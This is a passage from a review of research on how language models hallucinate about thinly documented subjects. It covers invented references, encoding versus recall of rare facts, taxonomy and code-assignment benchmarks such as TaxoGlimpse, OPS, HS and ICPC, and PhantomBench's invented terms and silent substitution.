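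Most of that accuracy came from the search. Before any language model ranked the candidates, the search program's first choice was right for 81 per cent of the full set of 13,390 phrases. When a phrase exactly matched a listed name or synonym, the whole system was right 99.9 per cent of the time. Hier and colleagues also gave their models exact official names, but those models had no list and were right about 9 per cent of the time.

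Phrases that shared no word with any listed name were much harder, and the system got 58 per cent of them right. Inconsistent naming can explain those errors, but thin coverage cannot, because the system had the complete list in every case.

### Invented references in four fields

Few subjects have codes to look up, but scholarly references can be checked in a similar way in any field, because a paper with a given title and authors either exists or does not. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for papers on 25 or 26 topics in each of four fields. Software compared the resulting 69,557 references with three publication databases and scored each match from 0 to 100 on title, authors and year. Naser counted a reference as hallucinated if its best score was below 80.

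By that definition, 26.6 per cent of references on natural language processing and AI were hallucinated, compared with 39.4 per cent in biomedicine, 41.8 per cent in climate and environmental science, and 50.1 per cent in structural engineering. Naser argues that the rates differ because AI researchers publish in free preprints, blogs and conference papers, which make up much of the training text, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals.

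The order of the fields is consistent with models making more errors where coverage is thin, but the percentages overstate how many references the models invented. Of the references classed as hallucinated, 58.3 per cent scored between 65 and 79, a band that Naser labels "probable real". Another model searched the web for 75 of these and found that 71 were genuine. Counting the whole band as real lowers the overall hallucination rate from about 42 to about 17 per cent. If the databases hold poorer records for engineering papers than for AI papers, some of the difference between fields comes from how the references were checked.

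The field rates also seem to combine two tasks, naming papers from memory and picking them from a supplied list. That would explain why the rates for naming papers from memory, 74.1 per cent for recent work and 55.0 per cent for seminal work, are both higher than the rate for any field. The field rates therefore don't measure how often a chatbot invents a reference when someone simply asks for one.

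Comparisons within a field avoid some of these problems. All ten models did worse on recent papers than on seminal ones, which more authors have had time to cite. Naser also describes an experiment by Linardon and colleagues (2025), who asked GPT-4o for references on mental disorders. The model fabricated 6 per cent of the references for major depressive disorder and 28 to 29 per cent for less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. All the topics belong to mental health, so differences in how fields publish are a less likely explanation for the gap.

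The choice of model affected the rate more than the field did. Rates ranged from 11.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Naser left out the largest models of the time, so even the lower figure is for a mid-sized model.

### Missing facts and facts that models fail to recall

A model may answer a question about a rare fact wrongly because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but fails to produce it in reply to a plain question. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases, so Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile that measures encoding and recall separately.

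The study used 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One concerns the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of the group Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test whether the model had encoded this fact, the researchers gave it the article's text up to Paterson's name and had it continue. In a second version, the same text ended with a direct question. The idea is that a model that stored the fact during training should be able to reproduce it in its original context.

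To test recall, the researchers removed the passage and asked four questions, two for the bassist in different wordings and two for the band Paterson had helped to form. Each model answered every question eight times and passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of the two encoding tasks, and as known only if the model passed all four recall questions.

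The researchers tested thirteen models and ran the recall questions both with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out intermediate text before it answers. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98 per cent of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95 per cent. Without thinking, the facts that a model had encoded but failed to recall made up 26 per cent of all the facts for Gemini 3 Pro and 34 per cent for GPT-5. With thinking, those shares fell to 11 and 12 per cent.

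To compare popular and rare facts, Calderon and colleagues ranked the articles by page views and took the top and bottom fifths. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Popular facts | Rare facts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Recalled without thinking, as a share of encoded facts | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| Recalled with or without thinking, as a share of encoded facts | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

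Out of 100 rare facts, the model had not encoded about five or six, and had encoded another 35 that it could not recall directly. With thinking, it recalled about 19 of those 35. Models with built-in thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and no more than 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model recall what it has already encoded. None of the questions needed several steps of reasoning, which supports that conclusion.

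Small models fit the older interpretation better. Gemma 3 1B, which has a billion weights, failed to encode 85 per cent of the facts, while the 27-billion-weight version failed to encode 23 per cent. In the three smallest Gemma models, recall failures were not the main cause of the gap between popular and rare facts. Kandpal, Mallen and their colleagues studied models from 2023 and earlier, so their explanation may have been right for those models but less so for later ones.

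### How much the definitions contribute

The contrast between the 5-point gap in encoding and the 21-point gap in recall depends partly on how Calderon and colleagues defined the two. A model needs one success out of two to count as encoding a fact, but four out of four to count as knowing it. Suppose a model has a 96 per cent chance of passing each recall question about a popular fact and an 89 per cent chance for a rare one. If the four results were independent, it would pass all four for 85 per cent of popular facts and 63 per cent of rare ones, so a 7-point difference on single questions would become a 22-point difference. Results on the same fact are not independent, so the true exaggeration is smaller, but it is unlikely to be zero.

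Many of the recall failures occur in only one direction. For 40 to 50 per cent of the facts that did not count as known, larger models failed only on the reverse questions, which ask for whatever the article mentions first. They could still answer the forward questions, such as one asking for a bassist's name.

The encoding test could err in the other direction by counting a fact as stored when the model had only guessed it from the hundred words of context. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers. The smallest Gemma model did poorly, which suggests that the passages alone are seldom enough to guess the answer, though a stronger model can guess better.

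Two further results support the distinction. In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones, so models could recognise answers they could not generate. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar gap in a model fine-tuned for one specialist field. The model's share of exact answers to open trivia questions fell from 65 to 44 per cent after fine-tuning, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed level or rose slightly. The open and multiple-choice scores come from different sets of questions, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison within WikiProfile.

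### Subjects with less text than a Wikipedia article

What is worth trying for a user depends on which side of the dispute is right. If the model has stored the right label, rewording the question or having the model think longer may bring it out. Otherwise, longer thinking may only produce a better-argued guess, and the user needs a source.

WikiProfile provides little evidence about the second situation, because its makers wanted even small models to pass some of the encoding tasks and so chose facts that models had probably stored. Developers tend to favour Wikipedia as training text, and that includes articles in the bottom fifth by page views. Types of a condition that appear in only two case reports are written about much less than anything in the test. Calderon and colleagues caution that the results may not hold for other kinds of text.

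*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on facts that few web pages repeat. It asked 100 questions about population and health statistics in Nigeria, such as its fertility rate, and matching questions about the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 answered 66 to 79 per cent of the British and American questions correctly, but only 28 or 29 per cent of the Nigerian ones. No model exceeded 31 per cent on the Nigerian questions in any of the five languages tested.

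All the Nigerian figures are public. Afolabi and colleagues think that models learn them poorly because they are in tables in PDF reports and seldom appear in running prose. Much the same is true of HPO codes.

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that in most cases the fact is missing from the model. Their main evidence is that accuracy on questions in a Nigerian language barely changed when models could answer in English. This rules out trouble expressing the answer in the Nigerian language, but not failed recall, because the models were not given the surrounding text of the report to complete, as Calderon and colleagues did with Wikipedia. The HPO results do not rule out failed recall either, because Hier and colleagues asked only the bare question.

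The results therefore have more than one possible explanation. Large models may have stored far fewer of these statistics and codes than of Wikipedia's facts, much as small models store fewer of Wikipedia's facts than large models do. Alternatively, large models may have stored many of the statistics and codes but rarely recall them when asked a plain question. The first explanation seems more likely for material that appears only once or twice, because a model has to see a fact before it can store it, but deciding between the two would require an encoding test on such material.

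*NaijaFacts* also consists mostly of numbers, so its results may not apply to names. The models averaged 59.8 per cent on the eleven Nigerian questions about the statistical system itself, such as what an abbreviation stands for, but 8.6 per cent on figures from the country's 2024 health survey. When Afolabi and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 about all 54 African countries, it scored 96 per cent on culture, 98 per cent on politics and 26 per cent on statistics. Some aspects of a subject can be well documented and others thinly, so a chatbot's good answers about a country or a disease are poor evidence that it will get the related codes and subtypes right.

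### What the counts leave open

Every count in these studies is a proxy for how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. PubMed Central is only one of many sources, and page views measure how many people read an article, not how much has been written. *NaijaFacts* shows how such a measure can mislead. The models' average scores in English were 50 per cent for the United States and 49 per cent for the United Kingdom, although the United States has a much larger presence online. Afolabi and colleagues infer that online prominence cannot explain the Nigerian deficit, but it still could if the benefit of extra text levels off once a country has enough of it.

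Plausible measures of frequency sometimes barely predict errors. *A systematic assessment of large language models’ knowledge of rare diseases* compared the signs that six models listed for rare diseases with those in expert databases. It used the Jaccard index, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. Two lists of ten signs with two in common score 2/18, or 0.11. The median was below 0.10 for all six models. When the comparison included only signs that patients often have, which one would expect to be written about more, the median was 0.11 for Claude 3.7 and 0.09 for GPT-4. Signs that are common among patients may not be common in print. The low scores may also partly reflect differences in wording, since a measure that gave credit for related terms showed better agreement.

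Rare items also differ from common ones in ways that could cause errors by themselves. They may be newer, have several competing names, or be easily confused with near-identical items. Hier and colleagues allowed for the length of a name and its place in the hierarchy, but not for its age, its number of synonyms or its similarity to other terms. Badhe and colleagues therefore treat low frequency as necessary but not sufficient for a fact to belong to the long tail.

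A sign's importance also complicates these comparisons. When a sign matters in many diseases, doctors write about it more, curators annotate it more often, and it is more likely to have a short, settled name. Because these factors rise together, a regression on existing terms cannot fully separate their effects. To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers have to vary how often a fact appears in the training text without changing the fact.

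## Tests of categories and codes that have a known right answer

Researchers can tell fabricated codes from misapplied ones when a published scheme lists every permitted label, a distinction Hier and colleagues did not make. Researchers have run such tests on shopping catalogues, language families, operations and customs tariffs, and the errors they found depend largely on whether the model had a list to choose from.

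### Ten schemes, from eBay to biology

*Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?* (Sun, Xin and colleagues, 2024) introduced TaxoGlimpse, a benchmark built from ten classification schemes. Four cover things most people know: the product categories of eBay, Amazon and Google, and Schema.org, a general vocabulary for data on web pages. The other six are for specialists. The smallest scheme has 595 categories and the largest, a classification of living organisms, has about 2.2 million.

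Each question concerned one link between a category and its parent, the category directly above it. The researchers named the real parent in half of the yes-or-no questions and a wrong one in the other half. A far wrong parent could be any other category from the same level as the real parent, while a near one had to be a sibling of the real parent. For the plant genus *Verbascum*, a far wrong parent could be a family of beetles, and a near one could be another family from the same order of plants. The multiple-choice questions offered the real parent and three of its siblings.

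The yes-or-no questions also allowed "I don't know" as an answer. These are GPT-4's results when the wrong parent categories were close to the right ones. Guessing yes or no would be right half the time. The last column is what is left after subtracting right answers and abstentions.

| Scheme | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay (products) | 92.1% | 0.3% | 7.6% |
| Google (products) | 85.7% | 1.1% | 13.2% |
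| Amazon (products) | 80.6% | 5.1% | 14.3% |
| Schema.org (web data) | 73.4% | 19.3% | 7.3% |
| ICD-10-CM (diseases) | 91.7% | 0.1% | 8.2% |
| OAE (adverse medical events) | 82.2% | 3.5% | 14.3% |
| ACM CCS (computer science topics) | 70.8% | 1.7% | 27.5% |
| NCBI Taxonomy (organisms) | 65.3% | 13.2% | 21.5% |
| GeoNames (geographical features) | 65.2% | 0.2% | 34.6% |
| Glottolog (languages) | 62.6% | 15.4% | 22.0% |

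On average, GPT-4 got 11 per cent of the questions wrong for the four familiar schemes and 21 per cent for the six specialist ones. Two specialist schemes, ICD-10-CM and OAE, did not fit this pattern. Sun and colleagues suggest that ICD-10-CM, the American version of the ICD-10 disease classification, is well represented in training text because insurers use it for billing. In OAE, a category's name often resembles its parent's, which makes the answer easy to guess.

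As on SimpleQA, the more accurate of two models could also make more errors. Claude 3 Opus got 24.4 per cent of the Glottolog questions right, compared with 62.6 per cent for GPT-4, but it answered "I don't know" to 71.4 per cent and was wrong on only 4.2 per cent. Flan-T5-3B, a small model, never answered "I don't know" and was wrong on 41.6 per cent.

### From Sino-Tibetan down to Hailu

Glottolog arranges languages in six levels, from families down to dialects. Sun and colleagues followed one chain from the Sino-Tibetan family through its Sinitic branch, Middle-Modern-Sinitic and Hakka-Chinese to the dialect Hailu. They asked GPT-4 about every link, with questions such as "Is Sinitic language a type of Sino-Tibetan language?" The right answer was always yes. GPT-4 was right about the upper links but wrong about the lowest two, from Hailu to Hakka-Chinese and from Hakka-Chinese to Middle-Modern-Sinitic.

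These two failures may have different causes. Little text mentions Hailu. Hakka is a well-known variety of Chinese, but few people other than linguists would write "Middle-Modern-Sinitic", so GPT-4 may have lacked the category name rather than information about the language.

Accuracy fell towards the most specific level in most of the ten schemes. In the classification of organisms, however, most models did little better than guessing at the middle levels and then improved sharply at the last step, from species to genus. The name of a species contains the name of its genus, so anyone can see that *Verbascum chaixii* belongs to *Verbascum* without knowing anything about the plant. Species make up about 94 per cent of that scheme, and most of them are surely obscure. A model can therefore give the right label for a thinly covered item if the item's name contains the label.

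Asking models to reason step by step, or showing them worked examples, made little difference to the best ones. Fine-tuning on the subjects helped more, raising Flan-T5-3B's average score from 72.5 to 81.9 per cent when the wrong parent categories were close to the right ones. GPT-4 scored 77.0 per cent. GPT-4 is much more capable in general, so this suggests that it lacked information about the schemes rather than the ability to answer such questions.

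### Newer tests ask models to build schemes

TaxoGlimpse has no obvious successor that tests current models with the same kind of question. Recent benchmarks more often test whether a model can build a classification. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) had AI research agents find papers on a topic and arrange them in a hierarchy, and compared the results with 72 expert surveys. The best agent found only 20.9 per cent of the papers the experts had cited. Models organised the papers in 70 standard runs, and none of the runs produced a hierarchy as deep as the experts' average.

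*Controlled Knowledge Engineering for Taxonomy Induction with Tool-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) reports a small trial in which the larger of two GPT-5.6 models brought only limited and uneven gains. The method of directing the model mattered more in at least one case, where two methods used with the same GPT-5.6 model scored 0.92 and 0.30 on a 0-to-1 measure of structural quality.

Building a scheme and recalling an existing one are different tasks, so these results do not update GPT-4's scores. Current models would very probably do better on TaxoGlimpse, but its questions have been public since 2024, so anyone repeating the test would have to consider whether newer models were trained on them.

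### Few invented codes in a study of drug research

The pharmacoepidemiology study by Zhang and colleagues tested models on the design of drug studies. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had to supply medical codes for the drugs and outcomes in 46 published study plans. The models saw only the plans' titles and their own earlier answers. The researchers compared the models' codes with those in the plans and counted 113 matches and 364 errors.

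In most of the errors (268), the model omitted a code that the plan listed. The shares below cover only the 209 codes that the models supplied, because an omission is not a wrong label.

| Code supplied by the model | Number | Share of 209 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the plan | 113 | 54% |
| From a different coding system | 62 | 30% |
| Right system, unrelated code | 18 | 9% |
| Right system, too broad | 9 | 4% |
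| Malformed or non-existent | 5 | 2% |
| Other mismatch | 2 | 1% |

The 62 codes from another system count as off-topic labels, but almost all of them were the harmless numbering differences described earlier. Among the remaining errors, misapplied codes were about five times as common as fabricated ones.

The models invented few codes even though they had no list to choose from, probably for two reasons. They could leave out codes, and often did. The coding systems also included some of the best-documented ones in medicine, such as ICD-10.

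### GPT-5 and the codes for brain surgery

In *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026) used a scheme that is less well known internationally: OPS, the national catalogue of codes that German hospitals use to bill for operations. They gave GPT-5 surgeons' reports on 100 operations to remove meningiomas, which are tumours of the membranes around the brain, and asked for the codes. They repeated the test with different supporting material: the catalogue, a set of rules for using the most common codes, a list of phrases from 50 earlier reports with the matching codes, or all of these together.

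The hallucinations counted were either fabricated codes ("nonsense") or misapplied codes ("misuse"). The last column gives all other mistakes, such as missing codes, calculated by subtracting the hallucinations from the total.

| Material supplied | Reports coded correctly, out of 100 | Hallucinated codes | Reports with a hallucination | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 105 | 37 | 27 |
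| Catalogue | 44 | 51 | 38 | 27 |
| Rules | 79 | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| Example phrases | 70 | 2 | 2 | 33 |
| All three | 86 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

(The paper also gives 66 incorrectly coded reports for each of the first two rows, which is impossible if 44 out of 100 were correct.)

Giving GPT-5 the catalogue halved the number of hallucinated codes, but no fewer reports contained a hallucinated code, and the number of fully correct reports stayed at 44. Lehmann and colleagues think the catalogue helped so little because its 662 pages describe the codes without explaining how to choose between them. The rules did explain this, and with them the number of correct reports rose to 79. However, the researchers wrote the rules for one type of operation, and such rules are unlikely to exist for most obscure subjects.

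Averaged over the five set-ups, GPT-5 produced 18.8 fabricated and 15.6 misapplied codes per 100 reports. The fabricated codes were concentrated in fewer reports. Only 6.2 per cent of reports contained any, with about three in each, while 13 per cent contained a misapplied code.

### Choosing from search results

de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models as medical code selectors*, tested 33 models on the International Classification of Primary Care, a scheme of about 1,300 categories for general practice. The test used 437 expressions in Brazilian Portuguese that people had typed into a search engine for these codes. For each expression, the researchers put between 10 and 200 search results into the prompt and told the model to select one code, or to return an empty answer if none fitted.

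Invented codes almost disappeared from most models' answers. De Almeida and colleagues suspect that the search results in the prompt were responsible, though they did not test this. They did measure how the search results affected overall performance, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both wrong and missing codes. GPT-4o scored 0.43 without search results and between 0.70 and 0.74 with them. Always taking the search engine's first suggestion, without a language model, scored 0.80. The best model reached 0.87, so most of the performance came from the search.

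The models seldom used the option to return nothing, and the researchers found cases in which a model assigned a code to an unintelligible expression. In 49 per cent of the incorrect selections, the search results included a suitable code but the model picked another. In 35 per cent, the expression was too vague for any code, and in the remaining 16 per cent, a suitable code existed but the search missed it. An empty answer would have been correct in the last two groups, which make up about half of the incorrect selections.

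### Customs codes that are always valid

Customs authorities classify goods with the six-digit codes of the Harmonized System (HS). The first two digits identify one of 96 chapters, the first four identify one of 1,228 headings, and all six identify one of 5,612 subheadings. *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eleven small open models could assign these codes to descriptions of container cargo from the port of Busan. On average, the models got the chapter right for 37.9 per cent of descriptions, the heading for 19.8 per cent and the full code for 14.0 per cent.

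Part of this decline, which resembles the decline with depth in TaxoGlimpse, is arithmetic, because a full code can only be right if its chapter and heading are right too. The models lost more accuracy at the heading than at the subheading. They chose the right heading 52 per cent of the time when they had the right chapter, and the right subheading 71 per cent of the time when they had the right heading.

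Kim and colleagues then used a program that blocked any digit that could not lead to a real HS code, so every code the models produced was valid. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy rose from 21.8 to 31.3 per cent, but the rest of its answers, more than two-thirds of the total, were real codes for the wrong goods. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 11.3 to 1.5 per cent, because it tends to write digits in groups and the program allowed only one at a time. Combining this restriction with fine-tuning raised the eleven models' average accuracy to 62.7 per cent.

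These accuracies measure agreement with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers used to create the answer key because the port had no official codes. *ATLAS* (2025), by Yuvraj and Devarakonda, has a stronger key, taken from US customs rulings. The best model in that test got all ten digits of the US code right for 40 per cent of 200 products.

### Labels outside the permitted list

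Models sometimes use labels that are not on the list in the prompt. In *CEI*, Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) showed seven models 300 short scenes in which someone speaks indirectly, for example sarcastically, and told them to name the speaker's emotion using one of eight words. Of the 2,100 answers, 46 (2.2 per cent) contained a different label. The rate was 7.7 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 0.7 per cent for both Llama-3.1-70B and Grok-4.1-Fast.

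Two of the 46 answers were garbled. The rest used 19 ordinary words, including "pride", "gratitude" and "relief", which are real emotions that were not on the list. The most common, with ten uses, was "sarcasm", which describes how a person speaks rather than what they feel. These words are closer to off-topic labels than to fabricated ones. The models' average accuracy was only 20 per cent, and at most about 3 per cent of their wrong answers used a label from outside the list.

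Training a model on the list can make such departures even rarer. Kasliwal and Singh (2026), in *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation*, fine-tuned small models to sort messages between eBay buyers and sellers into 112 topics. Their largest model used a label outside this set in 100 of 39,172 cases, or 0.26 per cent. Most of these labels were plausible, such as "shipping-issue", which the model seems to have made up in the style of permitted topics like "Pickup-Location". A reader could easily mistake it for an official topic.

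### How a list of candidates changes the errors

A model may fabricate a label if it isn't given a list of candidates. Providing a list makes fabrication rare, and most of the remaining wrong labels are real ones that the model has misapplied. The number of misapplied labels can even rise, because a better list contains more labels that resemble the right one.

In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026) measured this effect on product listings from the Indian retailer Flipkart, which they sorted into 351 categories. In the first version, a search program proposed ten candidate categories and the model Qwen3-32B chose among them. The second version added categories that the model had previously confused with those ten. The third also included short rules for telling apart similar categories such as "Women's Western Wear" and "Women's Ethnic Wear".

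| Version | Right category missing from the list | Wrong choice when the right category was listed | Overall errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten candidates | 14% | 15.5% | 27% |
| Similar categories added | 1.9% | 21.9% | 23% |
| Similar categories and rules added | 1.9% | 17.1% | 19% |

The overall error rate combines the other two columns. With ten candidates, in about half of the errors the model chose the wrong category even though the right one was on the list. After the researchers added similar categories, the model made fewer errors overall, but about nine out of ten were of this kind.

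Off-topic labels depend less on the candidates than on how precisely the prompt specifies the scheme. Lehmann and colleagues asked for OPS codes and Kim and colleagues for six-digit HS codes, which left little room for labels from other schemes. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models used several coding systems, and the most common wrong labels were codes from systems other than the plan's.

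### Subjects without an answer key

All these tests need a published scheme, and a subject that has one is already better documented than most niche subjects. Glottolog covers obscure dialects, but it records where each one belongs, whereas no official list gives the types of a condition known from two case reports. Models probably fabricate more labels on such subjects than these tests suggest, since they have less text to learn from and there is no list to put in the prompt. Descriptive names are easier to guess than codes, so tests of codes may overstate how often models get such names wrong, which would partly offset this underestimate.

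The tests also provide little evidence about whether models confuse a subject with a better-known one. Even TaxoGlimpse's wrong parents that are far from the right one come from the same scheme, so no question tests whether a model confuses catathrenia with catatonia. Someone who asks a chatbot for the types of catathrenia doesn't name a scheme, so the chatbot has to choose one.

Answer keys can also be wrong or incomplete. De Almeida and colleagues note that four primary-care codes could apply to "chest pain", depending on whether the pain comes from the heart, the muscles, the airways or an unknown source. When they read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about "uso de droga" (drug use), they found that their key had left out a defensible code. In the study of emotions, the three human annotators chose three different labels for 94 of the 300 scenes. Researchers in small fields can similarly disagree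 over how to classify their subject, and a grader using only one author's scheme would mark a label from a rival scheme as an error.

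## Questions about obscure and invented terms

A test that asks about things that do not exist needs no answer key. Any answer that describes an imaginary disease is wrong, so a grader only has to decide whether the model described it or abstained. Evaluators can invent thousands of such terms, even in fields too small to have a classification scheme, and can make new ones when the old ones turn up in training data.

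The results are useful here only if models treat invented terms much as they treat real but obscure ones. Jung and Gonen present evidence that they do. However, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found in *HALLUHARD* that models did worse on real but obscure things than on invented ones.

### How PhantomBench makes its terms

PhantomBench contains 62,411 invented items (36,901 terms and 25,510 names). Jung and Gonen built them from 17 collections of real terms and names. The terms come from medicine, science and law, and most of the names are for events, such as festivals, elections and accidents.

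To invent a term, the software took a real term of up to four words and replaced half of it with words from other terms or with blends such as "entermolecule". The results include "pericline circuit" and "hemophilia lymphoma". To invent a name, it looked for phrases that recur within a category, such as "Battle for", and added a rarer element, as in "Battle for Wagner".

This produced 109,573 candidates. The researchers searched the Dolma document collection for each one in four styles of capitalisation. They discarded the 31,001 that appeared at least once, then removed some of the names that shared a pattern.

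Some of the remaining items may still exist. Jung and Gonen checked a sample of 2,260 with Google Search, and 104 (4.6 per cent) appeared to be real. In a separate check, 156 (6.9 per cent) occurred in Dolma in slightly different wording. Leaving out either group changed no result by more than 1.7 percentage points.

The evidence that the invented terms are as plausible as rare real ones is weaker. The two raters compared 50 invented terms with only ten real ones, and their agreement was barely above chance (0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). With so little data, the lack of a significant difference means little. The raters also found the invented names noticeably more generic than real ones.

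Some invented terms, such as "levamisole dermatitis", have an obvious meaning. Levamisole is a real drug that can cause skin reactions, so "skin inflammation caused by levamisole" is a sensible reading even if no doctor uses the term. The scoring partly allows for this by counting an answer as an abstention if it breaks the term into its parts and offers a tentative guess. The same guess stated as fact counts as a hallucination, so the hallucination rate includes some answers that are overconfident rather than false.

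### Whether a term exists and what it means

Jung and Gonen asked whether each thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated or took place. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each answer abstained. On a sample of 120 answers, its judgements matched those of four human annotators about as well as the annotators matched one another. The hallucination rate is the share of all answers that did not abstain.

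Six small open models answered questions about the full set. On average, they hallucinated in 16.2 per cent of answers about whether something exists and 33.4 per cent of answers about what it means. Across all four questions, hallucination rates ranged from 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3 12B.

More models, including recent ones from Google, answered questions about a subset of 1,060 terms and 1,200 names. These are some of their hallucination rates:

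| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Names: does it exist? | Names: what does it mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 4.0% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 47.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4.1% | 54.8% | 4.7% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% | 10.4% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 8.7% | 18.9% |
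| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 9.0% | 30.8% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 67 of the 1,060 invented terms as real when asked whether they existed, but explained 441 of them when asked what they meant. So it explained at least 374 terms, more than a third of the set, that it did not accept as real when asked directly. It did no better than the two older Flash models on the questions about meaning.

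Jung and Gonen suggest that models are more likely to fabricate when the user assumes that a term exists, as a question about its meaning does. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a question about a term's date makes the same assumption. Gemini 3.6 Flash hallucinated on 14.1 per cent of the date questions about terms, a third of its rate for meanings. Llama 3.1 8B treated 14.3 per cent of the terms as real but gave a date for only 0.9 per cent.

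Jung and Gonen point out that a date has to be specific, while many different answers to a question about meaning sound acceptable. Models also hallucinated more when asked about a term's etymology, uses or relation to other terms than when asked for a date or place. The wording of the terms probably contributes too, since "hemophilia lymphoma" suggests a meaning but not a year. The scoring is also lenient towards some date answers. A reply that a term has no particular date counts as an abstention, even though the model has treated the term as real.

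PhantomBench includes no question about the types of an invented condition. The closest question is which things are most similar to it. A request for types assumes that the condition exists and that someone has divided it into types. The second assumption can be false when the first is true, as with a real condition that no specialist has subdivided. PhantomBench does not test that case, which may be common in thinly covered subjects.

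A low hallucination rate can also mean that a model abstains too readily. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B abstained most often on invented terms, but they also tended to abstain more than other models on common, real terms.

### Size, reasoning and specialist training

Larger models did not consistently hallucinate less. On questions about the location of invented events or things, Qwen 3's hallucination rate fell from 33 per cent with 1.7 billion weights to 16 per cent with 14 billion, then rose to 43 per cent with 32 billion. On questions about the meaning of terms, Llama's rate rose from 26 per cent with 8 billion weights to 51 per cent with 70 billion, but the two Llama models come from different releases, so size may not be the only cause.

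The two reasoning models, GPT-OSS 20B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, hallucinated at high rates on every question except whether the thing exists. Jung and Gonen see this as support for earlier findings that reasoning models hallucinate more. But they did not test either model with its reasoning switched off, so other differences in training could be responsible.

GPT-OSS 20B's hallucination rate on the meaning of terms fell from 54.8 per cent at the low reasoning setting to 41.0 per cent at the medium one. About a fifth of the medium-setting answers were cut off by the length limit, and the researchers left these out. Even if all of these had ended in a hallucination, the rate would have been 52.5 per cent, so the improvement is probably real. On questions about where a term originated, only a quarter of the medium-setting answers were complete, too few for a fair comparison.

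Specialist training had mixed effects. Google's MedGemma 4B hallucinated on 47 per cent of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90 per cent for the general model Gemma 3 4B. But the rate was 76 per cent for BioMistral 7B, a biomedical version of Mistral 7B, and 67 per cent for the original. On invented legal terms, it was 90 per cent for the legal model SaulLM 7B and 64 per cent for Mistral 7B. A medical model is therefore not necessarily less likely than a general one to hallucinate when asked about an obscure medical term.

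### False claims in answers that abstain

An answer can deny that a thing exists and still contain false statements about something related. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining answers and found that 23 made specific claims about related subjects. Eleven of those 23, or 17 per cent of all 64, contained something false or non-existent. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be from 10 to 28 per cent.

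One question concerned a "Delta Air train crash". Qwen 3 8B correctly replied that no such event was well documented, but then described a train derailment that it said had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017. The researchers marked this description as hallucinated, but the scoring counts the answer as a success. Similarly, a chatbot could correctly say that a condition has no recognised subtypes and then attribute invented subtypes to a related condition. A reader who sees the chatbot admit a limit may be more inclined to trust what follows.

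### Silent substitution

Models sometimes answer about a real concept instead of the term in the question, without mentioning the change. Jung and Gonen call this silent substitution. In their example, a model replaced the invented term "deathinducing excitation" with the death-inducing signaling complex, a real group of proteins involved in cell death. The explanation may be entirely correct about the proteins.

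Jung and Gonen's scoring has two categories, abstaining and providing information about the invented term, and an answer that silently substitutes another term fits neither. They place such answers outside the scope of their test, though they consider them undesirable because users are likely to miss the swap. If a model makes the change openly, for example by saying that the user may mean another term, the answer counts as an abstention, and the user can correct the misunderstanding.

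The researchers looked for substitutions among the answers judged to be hallucinations. Of these answers, 3,656 did not contain the invented term in its original spelling, and half of those contained a phrase that differed only slightly from it. In 327 cases, the altered phrase occurred in Dolma, so the model might have treated the invented term as a misspelling of a real one. The researchers read 97 of the 327 and found that the phrase meant the same thing as the invented term in 54, named a different concept in 29, and was unclear in 14.

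That check tested whether PhantomBench's invented terms are real terms in disguise, and it suggests that few are. It does not measure how often models switch to a different subject. The researchers found that many phrases that differed more from the invented term were extraction errors or open corrections, so they left the question for future work. Searching for answers that omit the original term would also miss many swaps. A reply that begins "The types of catathrenia are" and then lists the forms of catatonia contains the user's word, so it would not be among the 3,656.

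Off-topic labels arise through silent substitution when no codes are involved. An invented-term test can count such an answer as a hallucination, but this doesn't distinguish it from an answer with a made-up definition. The two errors need different checks, because a search may show that nobody uses a fabricated type name, while a search for "stuporous catatonia" finds plenty of reliable pages. To measure off-topic labels, a grader would have to record which concept each answer describes. PhantomBench would be a convenient place to start, because its makers know which real term each invented one came from.

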